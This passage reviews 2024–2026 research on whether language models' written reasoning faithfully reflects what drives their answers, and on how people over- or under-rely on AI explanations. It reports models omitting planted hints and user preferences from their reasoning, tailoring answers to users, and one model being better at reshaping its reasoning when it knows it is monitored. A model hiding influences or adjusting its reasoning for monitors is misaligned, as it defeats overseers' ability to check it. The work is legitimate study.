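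The researchers then looked at answers that agreed with the preference and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, the trace recorded this less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message. Some answers may have agreed with the preference by coincidence, although the researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position when the preference was absent.

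All these percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging an influence. Suppose a trace includes the fact that a professor favours B, followed by chemistry working that leads to B. A search for the word "professor" would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge would count it only if the professor's opinion is presented as a reason for the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The classifier that used only word patterns rated 74.4% of them as faithful. Word patterns backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a stricter judge, gave 69.7%. For hints from a professor, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B was first of the 12 by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgments.

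DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the panel method and 74.8% by Claude's judgments, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, which used different prompts and another version of the model. The higher figures from 2026 are therefore poor evidence that models have become more faithful. Even the classifier that found the most acknowledgements found none in 17.4% of cases. The exact rates are uncertain, but written reasoning clearly leaves out real influences.

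### Taking out one step

Written reasoning can also include reasons that made no difference. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested for this by deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence alone, and "sufficiency" is the share of single sentences that were enough to recover the answer. They combine the two in one score:

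score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4, film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.01 |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.00 |

Across 486 medical questions, deleting any one step of Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Its reasoning for one diagnosis had 11 steps, one of which noted a raised count of a type of white blood cell. A doctor might take that finding as important support, but the model would almost always have given the same diagnosis without that step.

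The result for Kimi-K2.5 shows that reasoning can help even when no single step matters. The model solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer at once and 96% when it wrote out steps. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that a user can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations.

However, a reason can have low necessity and still have played a part. If thin margins, heavy debt and falling sales would each justify refusing the bakery, deleting any one of them leaves the recommendation unchanged, even if all three counted. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review that called a film "very, very slow", and each step was enough on its own to give the verdict. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% in three models whose reasoning they had classed as decorative. The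 bakery's figures also conflict, because its long trading history counts against refusal. Individual steps might therefore matter more there than in a one-sided review.

High necessity doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model can depend on every sentence it writes and still leave out the professor's hint. Basu and Chakraborty found that models with high necessity scores were more likely to go along with a user's opinion.

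Asking for a more careful explanation made little difference. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote an average of about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Predicting the answer to a similar case

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do next. If the spring debt decided the bakery's case, the officer can expect a different recommendation for a similar bakery without the debt. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests are becoming less informative because newer models fall for planted hints less often. The open-weight models in Young's comparison of traces and answers still followed the hint in about 30% of responses, so this problem does not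 affect every model. But a prediction test can cover the ordinary facts of a case, while a hint test checks only one planted influence.

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They turned each record into a question with two possible answers and paired it with a similar question that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. This gave 7,000 pairs. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer the questions and explain their answers.

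Five language models then acted as predictors. They saw the first question and the answer, and predicted how the same model would answer the second question. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations add 9 points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. The gain would be 1 if explanations made every prediction correct, 0 if they left accuracy unchanged, and negative if they made predictions worse.

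Explanations made the answers of all 18 models easier to predict. They raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, achieving between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. Even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of that improvement unrealised, partly because the models' answers varied randomly. For Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved 35.6% of the possible improvement, while a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved 77.8%. The average share achieved with explanations was 42.8% for the diabetes questions but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

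About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for the most capable ones. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which the stated principle does not explain. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could have produced the reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

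Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. The drop in all five families is some evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the original computation, so most of the benefit may come from reading a sensible argument for the answer.

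A sensible-sounding explanation can mislead predictors when the model's behaviour is odd. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for unexpected responses, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" parameters to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the code did not implement. The researchers then trained two models to explain their own unusual responses. On new cases, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language descriptions of activations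 did not help predictors.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked the untrained versions of these two models whether removing a hint would change their answer. Qwen3-8B's response was almost always yes, whether or not the hint had mattered, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B's was almost always no. Training on tens of thousands of prompt edits with known results made both models more accurate. Qwen3-8B then correctly identified 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict, and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. But in a separate test, a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, so the results gave no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

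### People as predictors

The predictors in these experiments were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

The explanations made people much more confident but not much more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the gain in accuracy is 0.02 ÷ 0.386, or about 5%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time, and with so few participants the small rise in accuracy could be due to chance.

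Language models benefited far more in the same study. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Reasoning written before the answer and justifications written after it were about equally useful. On the questions that people also answered, people's and models' predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The gains Mayne and colleagues measured with models may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help a loan officer.

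Hong and Roth asked participants how they had made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the second question. They did harm when they contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question, which led some participants to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

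### What developers report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Developers now report more. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They found that Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking, which still appears consistently but has become less common in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports.

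OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful in some scenarios than that of a previous-generation model. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so what it does write may show less of how it reached an answer. It is also substantially better than earlier models at reshaping its written reasoning when it has information that someone is monitoring it. Davies and Bearman point out that this ability does not make its written reasoning unfaithful, but that a model would probably need it to hide its reasoning deliberately.

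The three companies use different measures, so their scores are hard to compare, and none publishes a full set of tests. Davies and Bearman recommend combining several tests, because each catches a different fault. Planted hints can expose reasons the model made up after settling on an answer. Deleting or altering steps can show that the model needed to write something, but that what it wrote made little difference. Rewording a trace can reveal a hidden code, because a model that relied on the exact wording would do worse afterwards. A single score would also be a poor target for training. Sun warns that methods for making reasoning more faithful improve particular measures, and that the gains may not carry over to others.

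### Using an explanation in a particular case

If the model's explanation is that the spring debt decided the bakery's case, the loan officer has a reasonable first guess about how it would treat similar businesses. On average, such guesses are better with an explanation than without one, at least when language models make them. But some explanations would lead every reader to the wrong prediction, and the officer can't tell from the text whether this is one of them, even with a longer explanation or a more detailed follow-up question.

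The officer could instead remove the spring debt from the figures and ask for a recommendation again in a new conversation, repeating this several times because the answers vary. If the model now usually recommends approval, the debt mattered. If it still recommends refusal, either the debt made no difference or another reason was enough on its own. This takes longer than asking the model whether the debt mattered, but it tests what the model does. It does not show whether refusal is the right decision, so the officer still has to check the size of the debt and judge whether the bakery can repay it.

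## Why do people think these systems more dependable than they are?

A loan officer who reads the model's advice on the bakery usually isn't shown the probability that it is right, and has to infer one from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people make this inference.

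### Judging an answer by its explanation

The first experiment had 122 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Eighty participants saw multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. After estimating the probability, they chose an answer themselves. The other 42 saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models are now several generations old.

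The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

They used two measures. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

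calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose people are 90% confident in half of a model's answers, but only 60% of those answers are right. They are 60% confident in the other half, and 50% of those are right. Their calibration error is the average difference between their confidence and the model's accuracy, which is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

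The second measure, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and people's.

The table gives both measures. The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, which looked at wording that reflected the model's confidence.

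| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, people, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

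With the default explanations, people were worse calibrated than the model in every case, though only slightly for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, they erred mainly by being overconfident. They were only a little better than chance at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread from low to high model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the chosen trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A participant who expected 85%, perhaps from using ChatGPT, would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time in both sets and for which people's calibration error was highest. It also can't explain the poor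 discrimination, because raising every estimate equally doesn't change which answers get the higher estimates.

Participants' own knowledge helped them little. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

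### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest were a single sentence of about nine words that stated the answer and the level of confidence but gave no reasons.

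People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a nine-word sentence.

The wording also changed people's confidence in the expected direction. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording reflected its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error fell below the model's own.

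This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the benefit. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error averaged 0.20 and the discrimination score 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with the default explanations. In a third experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar. However, matched wording did not make participants' final answers more accurate. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a right one.

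Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model sounds surer than its internal confidence warrants, though they tested neither. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't fully solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions.

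### Fluency as a sign of accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users confuse polished style with reliability. Citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing make an answer look like an expert wrote it, but a model can produce them for false statements as easily as for true ones.

Judging human advisers by their prose is more reasonable than judging generative systems that way. A colleague who writes four clear paragraphs about a bakery's cash flow has probably read the accounts, because the paragraphs would be hard to write otherwise. Polished text has also tended to come from institutions that check it. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, contrast journalism and academic research, which verify facts through explicit procedures, with models that generate text without any defined threshold of certainty.

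The length effect supports this account, since longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answer. Steyvers and colleagues think participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. They cite research on peer review in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained no more information. But the longer explanations in their experiment also gave more reasons, which participants may have found convincing. The researchers didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same explanation, so the result is only indirect evidence about fluency.

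### The feeling of having understood

An explanation can also make people think they understand more than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how a device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for knowledge of facts and procedures.

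The loan officer could likewise think that "the debt due in spring is too large for the bakery's margins" makes the recommendation clear, until someone asks how much debt would have been acceptable, or whether the same debt due in autumn would have led to a different answer.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues studied whether people overestimate how well they understand an AI system. They showed people without technical training a set of SHAP scores, which indicate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants rated their understanding of the system lower after the researchers tested it. The system was a conventional predictive model rather than a generative one, and the experiment did not show whether people also overestimated its accuracy.

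Hong and Roth's experiment is closer to the officer's situation because it used a language model's own explanations. These raised people's confidence in their predictions about the model much more than they raised the accuracy of those predictions. This fits the illusion of understanding, but people can be overconfident about predicting a system without thinking that it is usually right. It remains unclear how much the feeling of understanding leads people to overrate a system's dependability.

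### Generalising from one success

People also judge a system by what they have seen it do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about correcting grammar. Someone might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too, without ever having asked. Such guesses are usually right because related skills tend to go together in people.

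*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise about language models across 79 tasks. After seeing a model get something right or wrong, people judged where else it might succeed. Their judgments were consistent enough for software to predict, and the study compared those predictions with the models' actual performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

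A better model can do worse in use if people trust it with harder tasks. Suppose a weak model makes obvious mistakes, so a loan officer uses it only for form letters, and it gets 98% of them right. A stronger model writes an excellent analysis of a contract, so the officer gives it scanned accounts as well as letters, in equal numbers. It gets 99% of the letters right but only 90% of the accounts, or 94.5% overall. The officer now has more errors to deal with, even though the stronger model may be better at both tasks.

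### Why this inference still fails

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's success on one question is still a poor guide to its success on the next. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 sets of four close variants and put each question to 18 models six times.

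The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a broad index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scored 93.4% on single tries and 73.7% on this stricter test.

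Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a single failure in 16 tries counts as failure for the whole group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2% of single tries. If those failures had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 right about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Asking it one of those questions again would probably produce the same wrong answer, which the user might take as confirmation. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

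A model can fail on just one variant of a question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. The loan officer could test a system on three similar sets of accounts, get correct answers, and still get a wrong answer on the fourth.

Rewording a question can change whether a system answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared rewording a question with repeating it unchanged, using four older or smaller models and three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating did. On one set, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

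Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types, although people might expect a model to fail where they would struggle. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the tasks on which models were least accurate. If the officer uploads a scan of the bakery's accounts, the system might misread a number that the officer could read at a glance, and then reason well about cash flow from the wrong number.

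These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On questions without images, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the stricter test, so typing numbers in is probably safer than uploading a scan.

The wrong answers rarely included a warning. Anthropic's models included expressions of doubt or alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often correct answers included hedges, so users can't assume that a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

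### What a model does when it lacks the answer

A human adviser who doesn't know something may say so, and a client can learn how often a particular adviser bluffs. Models differ widely in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests them on factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. It reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

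hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out right answers. The firm also publishes the share of questions each model gets right and a net score, which is the right share minus the wrong share. The remaining figures in this table follow from those numbers:

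| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but also gives about six times as many wrong answers. Leaving aside partly right answers, Argon is right about 96% of the time when it answers, and Fable about 87%. Someone who has used Argon for months might reasonably conclude that it is right whenever it gives an answer, but it would be risky to assume the same of another model. Wrong answers would be less common in everyday use, because the firm removed questions from the test once they had become too easy for the models.

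The habit can also change when a company updates its product. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's leading model fell from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra replaced its predecessor. The rate then rose with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. A bank's staff might see only the same chat window throughout.

### Misled or out of date?

Many people, including many forecasters, have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Perhaps users' impressions are out of date, and they now underrate these systems rather than overrate them.

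The experiments do not rule this out. A person who gives every answer a 75% chance of being right is overconfident about PaLM 2, which was right half the time, and underconfident about a model that is right 90% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues found the smallest calibration gap for GPT-4o mini, the newest of their three models, which is consistent with this reading, although that model also answered a different kind of question. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has since earned a gold-medal result at an international programming contest and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Someone whose opinion dates from GPT-3.5 almost certainly underrates what current models can do. Whether people still overestimate the average accuracy of current models would have to be tested in new experiments.

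A person can underrate a system's overall ability and still fail to see where it goes wrong. People's discrimination score was about 0.6 for all three models, with no improvement for the newest. Updating their opinion of a system's overall ability would not necessarily help. If everyone raised every estimate by 10 percentage points, their calibration might improve, but their discrimination would stay the same because the order of the estimates would not change.

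Models also have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had a discrimination score of 0.71, which is typical of published results. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also mean withholding 52% of its right answers.

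Suppose a loan officer believes the system is right in 60 cases out of 100, when it is right in 80, and expects its mistakes to be in the most complicated applications. If most are actually in simple applications with scanned accounts, the officer will check the wrong files and accept many errors, despite underestimating the system's overall accuracy. Telling the officer the true figure would correct that estimate, but it could also lead the officer to check fewer files and miss even more errors.

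## What do people do with an answer that comes without an explanation?

The features that lead people to overrate an answer, such as length, structure and assertive reasons, are mostly in the text around it. Suppose the loan officer's system returned only "Do not lend to this bakery." The officer would have no polished argument to be impressed by, but also nothing to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared bare answers like this with answers that came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

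### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

The first study was a small one, meant to find out which features of a response affect people's reliance. In June 2024, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Two questions were factual, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado, and one was mathematical. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but they could not search the web themselves.

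ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in 9. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was about the same for those 9 wrong answers (6.15) as for the 33 right ones (5.97).

Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. Participants kept their original final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in two of those ChatGPT itself gave the right answer the second time.

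Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question involved doubling grains of rice across the squares of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant accepted the result until they found the mistake by checking a source.

ChatGPT explained its answers by default, so this study could not show what people do without an explanation. It did suggest that explanations persuade people partly because they seem to show how ChatGPT reached its answer. Nine of the 16 participants took them as more or less faithful accounts of that process, although such explanations often leave out what determined the answer.

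### One answer, four formats

The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 participants, all adults in the United States. Each answered eight questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional system that the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared its responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so that they could control whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to three sources. This 2 × 2 × 2 design gives eight kinds of response, and every participant saw one of each, paired with the questions at random. Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants did not know this and received no feedback.

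The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. They wrote 32 from two children's books of strange facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Each had two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better than these people did. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answer without an explanation was a one-sentence "no", and the answer with one added a paragraph with population figures.

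| Format | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence, right / wrong answers (1–7) | Wrote a follow-up question, right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 / 4.92 | 71.4% / 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 / 5.47 | 28.2% / 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 / 5.43 | 34.4% / 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 / 5.61 | 12.7% / 25.6% |

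Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Each agreement figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so taken alone, the rise from 78.2% to 82.8% could be due to chance.

People agreed with more of the wrong bare answers than the right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the choice of questions, since the wrong answers sounded more plausible. If participants would have got 44.5% right with no help, then right advice raised agreement with the right answer by 22.7 points, from 44.5% to 67.2%. Wrong advice raised agreement with the wrong answer by the same amount, from 55.5% to 78.2%. On that assumption, a bare answer influenced people equally whether it was right or wrong, which makes sense if they had no way to tell the difference.

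### Doubt without a way to check

Participants were less confident in their final answers when Theta gave no explanation. At least about two-thirds wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when there was an explanation. They rated the justification for right answers at 2.58 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.52 with one. In a closing questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation.

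Answers that visibly lacked an explanation made people more doubtful. This counts against the simplest claim about opacity, that people trust a system too much because they can't see how it reached its answer. Theta's explanations supported its answers but didn't describe how a model had reached them. The explained answers were therefore as opaque as the bare ones, yet people were more confident when they saw them. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because participants rated their confidence in their own final answers, not in Theta.

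Despite their doubts, they followed 78.2% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation. They couldn't search the web, and Theta did not reply to follow-up questions. Someone who doubted such an answer about Brazil could rely only on intuition, which was usually wrong on these questions.

A loan officer using a real system could ask it to explain an answer. The explanation would probably settle some of the officer's doubts, but in this experiment explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong answers.

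### Contradictions and unopened links

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and 73.2% when there was no explanation. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. These contradictions were easy to spot without expertise, but a misread figure in the bakery's accounts might contradict nothing else in the answer.

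Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. All the links in the experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of the sources language models supply.

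### Which format works best at which accuracy?

Theta was right only half the time, far less often than a system a bank would be likely to use. The agreement rates can still give an estimate for other systems. If the system is right in a share p of cases, then:

share of right decisions = p × (agreement with right answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

Compared with a bare answer, an explanation gains 11.0 points when the system is right and loses 4.6 when it is wrong. If p is the system's accuracy, the two formats break even when 11.0 × p = 4.6 × (1 − p), or at about 29%, and the explanation is better above that. Compared with sources alone, an explanation gains only 4.8 points when the system is right and loses 14.6 when it is wrong, so it is better only above about 75%.

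| System's accuracy | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.9% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 80% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Showing both beats an explanation alone at every accuracy, and beats sources alone above about 57%.

These estimates assume that the system's accuracy wouldn't affect how people behave. It probably would, because people who had seen a system get nearly everything right would follow it more often. The thresholds are also imprecise. If the true gain from an explanation over sources were 10 points instead of 4.8, the 75% threshold would fall to 59%. If there were no gain, sources alone would be better at any accuracy below 100%.

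With a system that is right 90% of the time, people shown bare answers would make 37.3 mistakes in 100 decisions. About 29.5 of those would come from rejecting right answers and only 7.8 from accepting wrong ones. This imbalance is exaggerated because the questions were hard and their right answers sounded unlikely. Still, with an accurate system, the main problem with leaving out explanations could be underreliance. Following every answer would produce 90 right decisions, more than people would make with any of the four formats.

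### Harder decisions

People who can't check an answer can still compare it with their own view, if they have one. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens as that view becomes less certain. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher. A simple predictive model suggested an answer each time. About half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the rest also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

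The analysis used 14 biographies on which the model was wrong and on which most volunteers in an earlier test had disagreed with it when working alone. This made it less likely that participants who chose the model's answer had simply reached it themselves. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed with one another when they had no suggestion:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

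Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular profession. Difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if people divide evenly among the five (*a* = 0.2).

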